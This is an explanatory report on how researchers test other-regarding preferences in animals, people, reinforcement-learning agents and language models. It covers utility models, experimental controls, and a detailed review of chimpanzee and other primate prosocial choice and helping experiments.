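# Testing other-regarding preferences in multi-agent AI systems

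## What a test of concern for others must show and rule out

An agent has an other-regarding preference if its choices depend on what another individual gets, apart from any gain to itself. Economists look for such preferences in people, and psychologists in animals and young children. More recently, AI researchers have begun looking for them in multi-agent systems, where several artificial agents share an environment and each agent's choices affect what the others get.

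Many of the tests are based on the prosocial choice test, in which two individuals sit side by side and one of them, the actor, can pull either of two levers. The left lever gives the actor a piece of food. The right lever gives the actor the same amount and also gives a piece to its neighbour, the recipient. Researchers write these options as 1/0 and 1/1, with the actor's payoff first. An actor indifferent to its neighbour has no reason to prefer either lever. If actors reliably pull the right lever, the recipient's food may be the reason, though there are usually several more mundane explanations too.

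A prosocial choice benefits the recipient, whether or not it costs the actor anything. An altruistic choice benefits the recipient at a cost to the actor. Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues (2016), in *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, note that most researchers define both terms by costs and benefits alone, while some include a concern for others in the definition. This report uses "prosocial" and "altruistic" only to describe a choice's effects, which an observer can see. An other-regarding preference is a reason for the choice, and it takes an experiment to show that the actor has one. Such a preference need not be kind, since an actor that gives up food to deprive its neighbour is also choosing according to what the neighbour gets.

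### Two models that predict the same choice

The simplest model adds a weighted copy of the recipient's payoff to the actor's own:

u = own payoff + w × other's payoff

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) uses this form in a theoretical study of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With w = 0, the actor ignores the recipient. With w = 1, it values the recipient's food as much as its own, and with w below zero, it is spiteful. Hashidate assumes there is no spite, but an experimenter cannot assume this.

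In the lever task, the 1/0 option is worth 1 and the 1/1 option is worth 1 + w. The design is attractive because the actor's own food cancels out, so the options differ only by w. But the choice reveals only the sign of w, since an actor with w = 0.01 and an actor with w = 2 should pull the same lever. To measure the size of w, the experimenter has to make the actor give up some of its own food to help the recipient. If the actor must give up c for the recipient to gain b, then under the model, the actor does so whenever w × b is greater than c. An actor that gives up one unit so that the recipient gets four therefore has a w of at least 0.25.

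Inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, leads to the same lever by another route. The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), gave it a formula that both economists and AI researchers still use. For n players with payoffs x₁ to xₙ, the utility of player i is

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

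The max(…, 0) keeps only positive gaps, so the α term sums the gaps to players who have more than player i, and the β term sums the gaps to players who have less. Dividing by n − 1 turns each sum into an average. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people mind being behind more than being ahead, and that β lies between 0 and 1. In the two-player case, a player who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. Fehr and Schmidt set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind and has α = 4 will give up one dollar to take 1.25 dollars away from the other player, so behaviour can be other-regarding without being kind.

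With two players, the models value three possible options as follows.

| Option (actor/recipient) | Weighted utility | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1/0 | 1 | 1 − β |
| 1/1 | 1 + w | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1 + 3w | 1 − 2α |

Any actor with a positive w or a positive β prefers 1/1 to 1/0, so the lever task alone cannot identify the motive. A choice between 1/1 and 1/3 distinguishes the two, because an actor with a positive w prefers 1/3 under the weighted model, while an inequity-averse actor prefers the equal split. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues list several primate experiments that set 1/0 against 1/3. That choice is also informative, but choosing 1/0 is ambiguous, because the actor may care nothing for the recipient or may dislike getting less than the recipient.

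Good experiments with people can leave the same ambiguity. In *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*, D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues (2026) asked 652 participants to choose among three ways of dividing 96 points between themselves and three strangers. The most generous division lowered the chooser's share from 30 points to 24 and raised the strangers' average from 22 to 24. The total was fixed and the strangers had no move to make, so neither a wish for a bigger total nor guesses about the strangers' behaviour could explain generosity. But the divisions that gave the strangers more were also more equal, and D'Ecclesiis and colleagues say that the task cannot distinguish concern for others from a preference for equality. The linear formulas do require different parameter values for the most generous choice. Since each point the chooser gives up is one point gained by the others, the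 weighted model needs a w above 1, whereas the Fehr–Schmidt formula needs a β above 0.75.

There may also be motives that neither formula contains. In *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, Tappin and Capraro (2018) paid each chooser a fixed 13 cents and let them decide what two other people got: 13 cents each, or 23 for one and 13 for the other. A positive w favours the larger total and inequity aversion favours the equal split, so the design separates the two. Choices varied with the wording. About 69% took the larger total when the labels presented it as generous, and about 40% took it when the labels presented equality as fair. Tappin and Capraro conclude that many people want to do whatever they think is right and have no fixed preference for one distribution over another.

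Economists have formalized a related motive and named it after Kant. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) includes it in a utility function for language models, alongside self-interest and inequality aversion. The paper notes that this motive differs in kind from altruism because the agent evaluates its rule as if everyone followed it, so payoffs that never arise in actual play still count. Whether such an agent is other-regarding depends on a further test, in which the experimenter changes how much the recipient gains but keeps the wording fixed. If the agent's behaviour stays the same, it is following a rule about giving, not responding to the recipient's outcome.

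### What "own payoff" means for an artificial agent

The payoff is food for an animal and usually money for a person. It has to be defined more carefully for artificial agents, because "reward" has a technical meaning for one kind of agent and hardly any for the other.

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation of its environment, such as a small picture of a grid with fruit trees, and selects an action. A reward function, a rule that programmers write, then returns a number. Training adjusts the agent's internal parameters so that actions leading to higher totals become more likely. The reward is a training signal, which the agent need not enjoy. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023), the agents stop learning from reward after training and adapt to new situations at test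 time through their memory, without any reward signal. Programmers can also add a term to the reward function that depends on what other agents receive, and Mao and colleagues treat this as equivalent to giving the agent an other-regarding preference. "Own payoff" must then mean the reward the agent gets from the environment for itself, before programmers add the social term. Otherwise every agent with such a term would count as selfish, even when it helps its partner, because helping also raises its own total. Unlike animals, these agents can provide a positive control, because experimenters can build one to have the preference and check that their test detects it.

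A language-model agent works quite differently. A language model is a neural network that developers first train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. It becomes an agent when a program describes a situation to it in words (the prompt), treats its written reply as an action, and reports back what happened. The later training did use reward, but that reward was for the quality of answers and ended before the experiment began. The ten dollars or hundred tokens in the experiment are normally a stipulated payoff, which appears only in the prompt and is never delivered. When researchers estimate a w for such an agent, they measure how its replies vary with the numbers in the prompt. This pattern can be stable and useful to know, but the agent normally gives up nothing real, unlike an animal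 that goes without food.

### Rival explanations and their controls

An actor may keep choosing 1/1 for reasons other than a preference about the recipient's outcome. Six such explanations come up often, and each has a matching control.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that counts against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Habit or side preference | Non-social control: the same task with no recipient able to benefit | The actor makes the "prosocial" choice less often |
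| Failure to understand the task | Comprehension test: the actor works the same levers for itself, or answers questions about who gets what | The actor passes |
| By-product benefit: the actor would have done the same thing anyway | Reversed consequences: the other option now benefits the recipient | The actor's choice follows the benefit |
| Expected repayment | Anonymous one-shot play: the parties cannot recognise each other or meet again | The actor still gives |
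| A request or instruction | Silent recipient: nobody begs, asks or tells the actor to be generous | The actor still gives |
| A hidden reward to the actor | Reward audit: a full count of what the actor gets from each option | The prosocial option pays the actor no more than the alternative |

An experiment with pet dogs shows how much depends on the exact form of the non-social control. In *Task Differences and Prosociality*, Dale, Quervel-Chaumette and colleagues (2016) taught 15 dogs to touch tokens with their noses. One token sent a piece of sausage into the next enclosure, another did nothing, and in the test neither token fed the dog that touched it. In sessions of up to 40 trials, the dogs chose the giving token 15.9 times on average when a dog from their own household was next door, and 9.4 times when the enclosure was empty. They presumably chose it when the enclosure was empty out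 of habit, from training sessions in which they could walk through and eat the sausage themselves. The additional choices when a housemate was present look like concern for that dog.

Then the experimenters kept the housemate in view but put it where it could not reach the sausage. The dogs still gave 13.9 times, statistically indistinguishable from 15.9. A companion's mere presence can make an animal more active, an effect called social facilitation, and Dale and colleagues could not exclude it. They doubted that it was the main cause, since 13.9 did not differ reliably from 9.4 either. With 15 dogs, the true rate in this condition could match either of the other two. In an earlier experiment by the same group, other dogs pulled trays on which they could see the food. They pulled clearly more often for a housemate that could eat (20.5 times) than for one that could not (12.9). By 2016, Marshall-Pescini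 and colleagues knew of only two prosocial choice experiments that had included this stricter control.

A test must also check that the actor understands its choices. An actor that does not know what the levers do may choose at random and hide a real preference, or may repeat whatever its training rewarded and appear generous. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues criticise many animal experiments for giving the animals only a few trials to experience the outcomes, and some for assuming that the animals had learned what a token meant after as few as ten trials. In one chimpanzee experiment that did check, the animals picked the lever that would have fed them on only 58% of trials. When Tappin and Capraro asked their online human participants which choice would earn them most and which would equalise the payoffs, about 26% answered wrongly or not at all and did not continue. For language models,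 *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the agent's decision errors together with its preferences over money and inequality, so that a mistaken choice is not counted as a preference for that outcome.

By-product benefits are harder to catch, and a non-social control can miss them. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues discuss a macaque experiment in which each lever stood near a different compartment. A monkey that simply liked to sit beside its friend would have pulled the nearest lever and fed the friend by accident. Emptying the friend's compartment also removes the reason to sit there, so giving falls just as it would if the monkey cared about feeding its friend. The experimenters checked for this and found that where the monkeys spent their time did not correlate with which lever they pulled. Stacking the levers vertically keeps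 a side preference from affecting the choice. Swapping which lever feeds the friend is a more direct check, because an actor that chooses by location will keep pulling the same lever, while one that chooses by outcome will switch.

When two parties expect to interact again, one may help the other in order to get something back later. *Why social preferences matter* distinguishes this kind of cooperation in a repeated game from returning a kindness with nothing further to gain, and counts only the latter as a social preference. Experiments with people therefore tend to use anonymous strangers who meet only once. Animal experiments rarely can, because putting unfamiliar animals together is risky, so most animal recipients are companions who may return the favour later.

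With artificial agents, the experimenter controls who meets whom. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents play ten rounds in groups and then make one-shot decisions, in some of which aliases prevent them from recognising each other. Even a single anonymous meeting does not fully isolate concern for others if both players have a choice to make. Hashidate shows that cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can depend more on what each player believes about the other's altruism than on how altruistic either of them is. The dictator game avoids this problem because one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) uses it with language models for this reason.

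Keeping the recipient silent rules out pressure from the recipient as the reason for giving. Such pressure has inconsistent effects in animals. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues found experiments in which begging or reaching increased giving, others in which it made no difference, and one in which monkeys gave less to a partner that reached for the food.

A prompt can influence how much a language model gives, much as begging influences people. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model playing the dictator game gave away 46.4% of the money on average under a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt cast it as a generous person, and 22.1% when the prompt cast it as a selfish one. Since a sentence of instruction can halve the model's apparent generosity, we can trust the 46.4% figure only as far as we trust that the neutral prompt is neutral. *Benevolent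 Dictators?* addresses this problem by testing many neutral rewordings of the same question, but no prompt can remove the instructions that a model absorbed in training.

Published designs have failed the reward audit. Tappin and Capraro wrote their paper partly because an earlier version of their game had this flaw. It paid the chooser 15 units for the option meant to show concern for the total and 13 for the equal option, so selfish people would have chosen the first and been counted as concerned for the total.

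An audit can also show that a task cannot reveal the preference. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, paired language-model agents in a foraging game where each pair goes to the midpoint of its members' choices and shares the result equally. If both always get the same amount, the weighted model reduces to (1 + w) × own payoff, and every w above −1 ranks the options identically. Okada and colleagues report a "social weight" averaging 0.21 for the agents and 0.34 for people, and call the underlying model other-regarding. But this weight measures how far the actor moves toward the place it expects its partner to choose, which could result from deference or imitation as easily as from any interest in what the partner earns.

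### Dependence on another's outcome, and feeling

The controls can establish that an actor's choice depends on what the recipient gets, but not whether the actor feels anything about it. The definition of an other-regarding preference neither requires nor rules out such a feeling. In people, many psychologists trace prosocial behaviour to empathy (sharing another's emotion) and sympathy (feeling concern for another). Some extend this account to animals, while others explain animal giving by a taste for company or a wish to avoid harassment. Experimenters who want to test these theories of why the choice depends on the recipient's outcome have to collect other evidence. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues, for instance, used a questionnaire to measure perspective taking separately from the division of points.

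Mao and colleagues propose to assess artificial agents by behaviour alone, as researchers already assess animals and infants. They accept that the inner properties such tests seem to measure may have no counterpart in a machine. Their example is a charity volunteer who may be there only to impress a date. An observer could learn something about the volunteer's motive by sending the date to work elsewhere and seeing whether the volunteer still turns up. The distinction between behaviour and inner properties is especially clear with reinforcement learning agents. A programmer can add one line to the reward function that gives the partner's payoff a weight, w, of 0.5, and the resulting dependence on that payoff is real whatever one thinks about machine feelings.

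A language model can describe itself as caring about others, but that description comes from the same training on human text as everything else it writes, so it is weak evidence of feeling. It also cannot substitute for observing the model's choices, since a model may report a concern that makes no difference to what it picks. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) therefore measures models' self-reported altruism separately from what they select when they must choose between an option that benefits themselves and one that benefits someone else.

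## Chimpanzees choosing food for a partner

Researchers first gave chimpanzees the prosocial choice test to investigate when concern for others evolved. If chimpanzees care whether a companion eats, that concern may well be older than the split between their ancestors and ours, about six million years ago. Otherwise, it may have evolved only in the human line. Two decades of experiments have produced conflicting results, and much of the disagreement is about what the tests measure.

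### How the test works

In the standard version, an experimenter baits two trays in view of both animals, the 1/1 tray at both ends and the 1/0 tray at the actor's end only. The actor pulls one tray within reach, and each animal eats any food at its end. The experimenter puts the 1/1 tray on each side equally often, so an actor that always pulls the tray on the left will pick 1/1 half the time. For the non-social control, the experimenter usually leaves the neighbouring enclosure empty.

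The control without a partner is especially important for chimpanzees. *Evolutionary Foundations of Human Prosocial Sentiments* (Silk and House, 2011) points out that they tend to choose the larger number of food items regardless of who gets them, and the 1/1 tray holds two items while the other holds one. The measure is therefore the rate of 1/1 choices with a partner minus the rate without one. An actor that picks 1/1 on 70% of trials in both conditions scores zero. One that picks it on 55% of trials with a partner and 40% without scores 15 percentage points, even though it picks 1/1 less often. A negative score suggests that the actor wants to deprive its partner. A score near zero suggests indifference, provided that the actor understood the choice.

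The raw rate can be very misleading. In *Insights into Intraspecies Variation in Primate Prosocial Behavior* (Drayton and Santos, 2014), four capuchin monkeys chose between symbols on a touch screen. When one symbol sent cereal to the next enclosure and the other sent nothing, the monkeys sent the cereal on 90% of trials, but their choices did not differ reliably when that enclosure was empty. In a further control, the actor could reach both food cups, so 1/1 gave it twice as much food as 1/0, yet the monkeys still showed no preference for 1/1. They had evidently not understood what those symbols did, so their score of zero is weak evidence about their attitude to the neighbour.

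Silk and House found something similar when they pooled the chimpanzee experiments published by 2011. The median rate of prosocial responses was 51%. Rates tended to be higher in prosocial choice tests than in helping tasks. But in prosocial choice tests, chimpanzees mostly choose the same way whether or not a partner is present, while in helping tasks they often give the prosocial response more when someone needs help than when nobody does. Ranking the experiments by raw rate would therefore tend to put those with weaker evidence of prosocial preferences first.

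Some experimenters control for side bias by choosing where the partner sits. In *Generous Leaders and Selfish Underdogs* (2010), each long-tailed macaque sat between two compartments and could pull food towards either. The experimenters first measured which side the macaque favoured when both compartments were empty, then put the partner on the other side, so the macaque had to go against its usual preference to feed its partner.

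### Indifference in 2005 and generosity in 2011

Silk and colleagues ran the original chimpanzee test in 2005 at two captive facilities, with familiar group members as partners and the food in plain view. *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees* (House, Silk and colleagues, 2014) later described the result: chimpanzees at both sites chose the same way whether the other enclosure held a partner or was empty. Silk, quoted in National Geographic's *Charity of the apes*, suggested that other-regarding preferences might be a derived property of the human species.

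Jensen and colleagues found a similar result in three rope-pulling experiments in Leipzig, published as *What's in it for me?* (2006). The first offered the usual choice between 1/1 and 1/0. In the second, the actor got nothing either way and could send food to another chimpanzee or to an empty room. In the third, it could prevent its partner from getting food. Silk and House report no difference between test and control in any of the three, so the chimpanzees appeared neither altruistic nor spiteful. They pulled much less often when they got no food themselves.

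Vonk and colleagues (2008) separated the two payoffs, so that one action fed the actor and an identical action fed the neighbour. The actor could perform both. According to Silk and House, the chimpanzees nearly always fed themselves first and then sometimes delivered the other piece of food. But they delivered it just as often to an empty enclosure, and did so less as the experiment went on. Some partners begged with gestures that correctly indicated the option that would feed them, but the begging had no consistent effect.

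*Spontaneous prosocial choice by chimpanzees* (Horner, Carter and colleagues, 2011) reported the opposite result from the Yerkes primate centre in Atlanta, using tokens instead of trays. The actor, one of seven adult females, picked a token from a bucket holding many of two kinds and traded it with the experimenter. One kind earned banana for both animals and the other for the actor only. The animals sat close together, and the banana came in paper that rustled loudly, so the actor could hear its partner eating. According to Live Science's *Like Humans, Chimps Show Selfless Behaviors*, all seven preferred the prosocial token. House and colleagues confirm that the actors chose it more often with a partner than without one.

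In the Yerkes statement *Chimpanzees are spontaneously generous after all* (2011), Horner and her co-author Frans de Waal blamed earlier studies' failure to find generosity on their design, including complicated apparatus. According to EarthSky, they also argued that pressure from partners could not explain the giving, because the females gave less to partners that begged persistently or spat water at them.

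Mendonça, Dahl and colleagues (2018), in *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees*, report that the females made the prosocial choice 60% of the time, although EarthSky called the preference overwhelming. Defenders of the finding say the females still made selfish choices because animals rarely settle on one option and keep sampling the other. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, a co-author of the Leipzig study, told The New York Times (2011) that the results were uninterpretable because the control sessions came after the test sessions, and the chimpanzees might have tired of the two-piece option by then.

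Tennie, Jensen and Call (*The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, 2016) add that the actors may have learned to like the sound of food being unwrapped. The partner-absent control does little to rule this out, because without a partner to unwrap the second piece, the extra rustling presumably stops too. Tennie and colleagues also note that Horner's team never checked whether the females understood the exchange.

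### A touch screen in Kyoto and trays in Antwerp

Mendonça and colleagues wanted many more trials per animal, so they tested three mother-and-offspring pairs on touch screens at Kyoto University. In each trial, the actor chose one of three shapes. One gave both animals a piece of apple, one gave it only to the actor, and one gave it only to the recipient. On average, the six chimpanzees chose the shape that fed both animals in 79% of their 144 trials each. Five preferred that shape, but the sixth, a mother called Pan, chose the one that fed only herself in 70% of trials.

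An actor that understood the shapes and cared only about its own apple would ignore the third and split its choices evenly between the other two. The expected rate is therefore 50%, and 79% is well above it. But Mendonça and colleagues compared the choices with chance, and their procedure includes no sessions with the partner absent. Each shape also stayed in the same place on the screen for any given animal, so the choices could reflect a habit of touching one spot. Cleo, one of the offspring, touched the prosocial shape on every trial. The training could also have encouraged such habits, because the chimpanzees first learned the sounds of the feeders while alone and with access to both, when they could eat the food from the partner's feeder themselves.

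In the final experiment, Mendonça and colleagues removed the prosocial option, and most of the generosity disappeared. The three mothers fed themselves rather than their offspring on 98% to 100% of trials. Among the offspring, Ayumu fed himself on 98% of trials, Pal split her choices evenly, and Cleo fed her mother on about two trials in three. Mendonça and colleagues suspect that the offspring were trying to avoid trouble with their mothers, who sat about 40 centimetres away in the same compartment. If so, concern for the recipient may have played the smallest part in the study's most altruistic choices.

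The mothers' two results are compatible in principle. In the weighted model, any weight w between 0 and 1 on the partner's food makes 1/1 better than 1/0 and 1/0 better than 0/1. An ape can therefore have a real but modest concern for its partner and still refuse to go without apple for its partner's sake. The missing control would have helped to show whether these apes had any such concern.

Many researchers consider bonobos more peaceful and tolerant than chimpanzees, so they seemed more likely to choose food for a partner. In *Adult bonobos show no prosociality in both prosocial choice task and group service paradigm*, Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022) tested a group of 13 at a zoo near Antwerp, Belgium, without separating any of them. The bonobos first had to pass a check in which an actor alone with the apparatus could collect the food at both ends, and had to choose the 1/1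 tray on eight of ten consecutive trials. Seven passed, and they then chose for whichever group member sat at the far end. In the control, the receiver could see the food through a clear panel but couldn't reach it.

Whether the receiver could reach the food made no reliable difference to how often the bonobos chose 1/1, but the position of the tray did. Verspeek and colleagues stacked the trays vertically, and the odds of a 1/1 choice were 3.3 times higher when that tray was on the bottom. This preference did not bias the comparison, because the experimenters put the 1/1 tray on top and on the bottom equally often, but it does suggest that the animals paid little attention to the far end. The control sessions came last here too, but if the bonobos had tired of the 1/1 option by then, they would have chosen it less often in the control and looked more generous than they were.

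Verspeek and colleagues then tried a simpler task in which the actor got nothing. The actor could either leave a handle alone or pull it and hold it while another bonobo took half a grape. In five sessions of 70 trials, the group made eight deliveries, all by three animals under eight years old.

### The actor's own food as a competing reward

Chimpanzees that seem indifferent in a choice test have helped in other experiments. In the third study of Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, a chimpanzee tried to get through a door held shut by a chain. Another chimpanzee, the actor, could release the chain from a different room by pulling out a peg. Actors released the chain more often when the food was behind that door than when it was behind a different one. The actors could not see the food and had no way to get it.

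One explanation is that chimpanzees do have some concern for others, but the food in the choice test hides it. Tennie and colleagues describe, and then reject, the proposal that chimpanzees help when they have no competing interest. Tomasello gave The New York Times a version of it, saying that chimpanzees help others but do not give up their own food for them. In the weighted model, 1/1 beats 1/0 by w, and 0/1 beats 0/0 by the same amount. This explanation instead implies that w shrinks, or stops affecting behaviour, when the actor is about to eat.

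This might happen through distraction, if an ape focused on its own piece of banana doesn't notice its neighbour's. If so, making the actor's reward less conspicuous should lead to more prosocial choices. Horner's hidden, wrapped banana fits that prediction. So does a capuchin experiment that *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* (2023) describes, in which the monkeys chose prosocially once the experimenters delayed the actor's reward after the choice. The Leipzig chimpanzees don't fit it well. In the second experiment they had no food of their own to distract them, but they still treated an occupied room and an empty one alike. Vonk's chimpanzees had usually taken their own food by the time they could deliver the other piece, and they were no more discriminating.

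The other possibility is that chimpanzees treat their partner as a rival. They compete for food in the wild, and an ape that sees food as a fixed supply may not want its neighbour to have any. Silk and House object that such an ape should prefer 1/0 to 1/1, and that none of the studies they reviewed found that preference. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, also found that chimpanzees would retaliate against theft but would not knock a companion's food away just because the companion had ended up with more.

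Rivalry over food might be too weak to produce open spite but still cancel out a generous impulse. If so, apes should help more when the item they hand over is not food. In *Chimpanzees help conspecifics obtain food and non-food items* (Melis, Warneken and colleagues, 2010), actors could release a peg so that either food or a token slid down a ramp to a recipient, who could trade the token for food out of the actor's sight. Later accounts of the result disagree. Silk and House say that the actors released food more often than tokens, while Tennie and colleagues say that there was no difference. In both accounts, the chimpanzees were at least as helpful with food as with tokens.

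House and colleagues tested the competing-reward idea against another explanation, that choice tests are too complicated, by using several payoffs on a single apparatus. Socially housed chimpanzees in Texas were free to approach and pull a handle that tipped two food bins within reach, or to do nothing. One bin was for whoever pulled, and the other, more than an arm span away, was for any other chimpanzee. They pulled on 15% of trials when only the recipient's bin held apple (0/1), 5% when both bins were empty, and 7% when a piece of apple was visible but out of everyone's reach.

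Concern for others should produce this pattern, and the third condition rules out excitement at the sight of food as the explanation. But the effect is small, with about 11 pulls in 72 trials (15%) compared with about four in 78 (5%). House and colleagues estimate that the odds of a pull were 3.4 times higher when there was food for the recipient, with a standard error of 2.1.

The chimpanzees pulled almost every time the actor's own bin held food, so these trials couldn't show whether they also cared about the other bin. They never refused a payoff of one piece for the actor and three for the recipient. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula with one recipient, an actor is better off refusing that payoff if α, its dislike of getting less than the other, is above 0.5. So if these chimpanzees minded getting less at all, their α was below 0.5.

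In their second study, House and colleagues set out two pairs of bins, and the actor had to choose between handles, as in the standard test. The evidence of generosity was weaker. They conclude that task complexity may account for much of the variation between experiments, but leave open how it affects the apes, who may find a harder task confusing or just boring.

*Impact of internal and external factors on prosocial choices in rhesus macaques* (Sallet, Emberton and colleagues, 2021) shows especially clearly that how prosocial an animal appears depends on the options it is given. Twelve macaques in Oxford learned that wooden targets stood for food for self only, for both animals or for neither, and the experimenters later added a target for the other only. Between "self" and "both", the monkeys chose "both" on 70.7% of trials, though they varied a great deal and dominant animals were more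 generous than subordinate ones. In a second study with eight of the monkeys, the experimenters put an opaque container in the partner's box in place of the partner and kept delivering food to it. Prosocial choices fell sharply, so a preference for seeing two rewards delivered cannot explain them. The presence of a companion might explain them, as in the dog experiments, because no condition included a partner that was present but could not eat.

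No macaque behaved altruistically when the choice was between "self" and "other", but most preferred "both" to "self". An experimenter who had offered only one of these choices would have concluded either that the monkeys were selfish or that most were generous. As with the Kyoto mothers, a w between 0 and 1 is consistent with both results.

Experiments with monkeys have also given mixed results. In those that Silk and House review, marmosets sent food to a neighbour more often than to an empty enclosure, though whether they did so depended on their age and sex. Cotton-top tamarins ignored their mates in one experiment and fed them in another, but only when the mate had just fed them. Capuchins sent better food more often when a neighbour was there to eat it, by about eight percentage points according to Drayton and Santos.

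Marmosets and tamarins are cooperative breeders, which means group members other than the mother help raise the young. Verspeek and colleagues cite a comparison of 15 primate species, including humans, in which the amount of such care was the best predictor of unprompted food giving. They also list cooperative breeders that did not give food and independent breeders that did.

### The same action with opposite effects

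Helping tasks avoid the problem of the actor's own food, but unlike choice tests, they let the actor only help or do nothing, so touching the apparatus for any reason will count as help. Tennie and colleagues suspected stimulus enhancement, in which chimpanzees become interested in an object because another chimpanzee is handling it. An ape that pulls a peg because its companion has been rattling the object attached to it may feed the companion without meaning to, which would be a by-product benefit.

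To separate the two, Tennie and colleagues gave the same action opposite effects in two groups. They tested chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, from a group that had done well in earlier helping studies. A recipient shook a clear box by a chain to get peanuts out. The actor, across a two-metre corridor, could pull out a wooden peg tied to the box. For six actors, the GO group, pulling the peg freed a jammed box so that the recipient could shake food out. For seven others, the NO-GO group, it jammed a box that had been working. Actors that wanted to help should pull the peg in the GO group and leave it alone in the NO-GO group, while spiteful ones should do the reverse. Actors interested only in the peg itself should behave the same in both groups.

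The chimpanzees behaved similarly in both conditions. GO actors initially released the peg at a rate of 83% and NO-GO actors at 86%. Both rates fell over 16 trials, with a brief recovery at the start of each session, a pattern animals typically show when they stop doing something that brings no reward. If Tennie and colleagues had run only one group, the early trials would have looked like strong evidence of helping in the GO group or of spite in the NO-GO group.

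However, the actors had never used the apparatus and could learn what the peg did only by watching its effect on the recipient. A later check suggested that they had not learned this. The actors could now go through a passage to the food room and collect the peanuts themselves, but the NO-GO chimpanzees still pulled the peg on 61% of trials, which jammed their own box. The GO chimpanzees pulled it on only 25% of trials, although pulling would have given them food.

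In a second experiment, Tennie and colleagues therefore trained the actors to get peanuts for themselves. Two NO-GO animals failed and dropped out. The rest seemed to have learned the task. GO actors released the peg on 96% of trials when they could eat the peanuts, and NO-GO actors released it on none. When the recipients came back, both groups hardly touched the peg, and it made no difference whether the recipient sat at the food box or in a side room where it could not eat. Tennie and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees are indifferent to what their actions do for others, and that earlier experiments had created an illusion of helping.

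### The case for chimpanzee helping

Melis, Engelmann and Warneken (2018), in *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct*, dispute nearly every step of that argument. They regard the first experiment as uninformative because the actors failed the check of whether they understood what the peg did. They also doubt the second, because the NO-GO box was already delivering peanuts when training began. A chimpanzee could ignore the peg, go straight to the food and score a perfect 0% without knowing that the peg did anything. If so, the NO-GO group has to be set aside, and the only comparison left is between the six GO actors' behaviour and their own behaviour when the recipient sat elsewhere.

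The behaviour of those six is still hard to reconcile with the view that chimpanzees help. They knew how to free the box and did so almost every time for their own benefit, but rarely for a companion. Melis and colleagues respond that the actors may not have realised that anyone needed help, because the peanuts fell into an opaque trough and the recipient would have been shaking the box whether or not food came out. They think chimpanzees help mostly when someone shows a need. They pooled six earlier experiments and found that chimpanzees helped more when the recipient signalled, by an average of 0.73 standard deviations, which researchers usually count as a medium to large effect.

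The pooled figure does not show why signals matter. A recipient that reaches for a stick or rattles a door shows the actor what it wants, but it also draws the actor's attention to that object, as stimulus enhancement requires. Also, 57 of the pooled sample of 89 come from experiments in which chimpanzees handed things to people. Tennie and colleagues note that these animals' caregivers had sometimes rewarded them for handing objects back, and that occasional rewards produce very persistent habits. One of the experiments partly supports this worry. When Warneken's team made the chimpanzees climb 2.5 metres to fetch a stick, they fetched it more often than before, whether or not the person was reaching for it.

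Melis and colleagues do have evidence against stimulus enhancement in particular. Using videos of the door experiment, they scored how much the chain moved in each of 37 trials. If movement attracted the actors, more movement should have led to more releases, but it went with slightly fewer. They also point out that Tennie's own second experiment fails to support the hypothesis, because a recipient shaking the box should have drawn the actors to the peg more than a recipient sitting in a side room, and it did not. This point is weaker than it seems, because the actors had largely lost interest in the peg by then, leaving little attraction to detect.

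*The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* (2024) describes further precautions in the 2010 peg-and-ramp experiment. The experimenters trained the actors beforehand not to grab at everything and gave them other objects to play with. They still found more releases when a recipient was present and asking than in the control conditions.

Tool-giving experiments come closest to separating what a signal means from where it draws attention. In *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request* (2009), two chimpanzees in adjacent enclosures each needed a particular tool to get food, a stick for one and a straw for the other. They passed tools across more often when the experimenters had given each the wrong one, and usually did so after a request. Melis and colleagues cite a follow-up in which the recipient reached vaguely towards two possible tools and the actor reliably supplied the one that fitted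 the recipient's task. An actor that was only attracted to whatever the recipient reached for would not reliably choose the right tool. Tennie and colleagues attribute such results to begging, among other causes. A wish to stop the begging would explain why the actor gave something, but it would explain why the actor gave the right tool only if no other tool stopped the begging.

If chimpanzees need a request before they help, that would help explain why they fail the standard choice test, where a partner waiting quietly beside a tray may not seem to need anything. But begging had no consistent effect in Vonk's study, and Horner's actors gave less to partners that made a fuss. Silk and House also describe an experiment by Greenberg and colleagues (2010) in which two chimpanzees pulled a platform along a track together. After collecting its own food, one would keep pulling until the platform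 reached the place where the other could eat, although requests were rare. Silk and House concluded that none of the proposed explanations fitted all the results.

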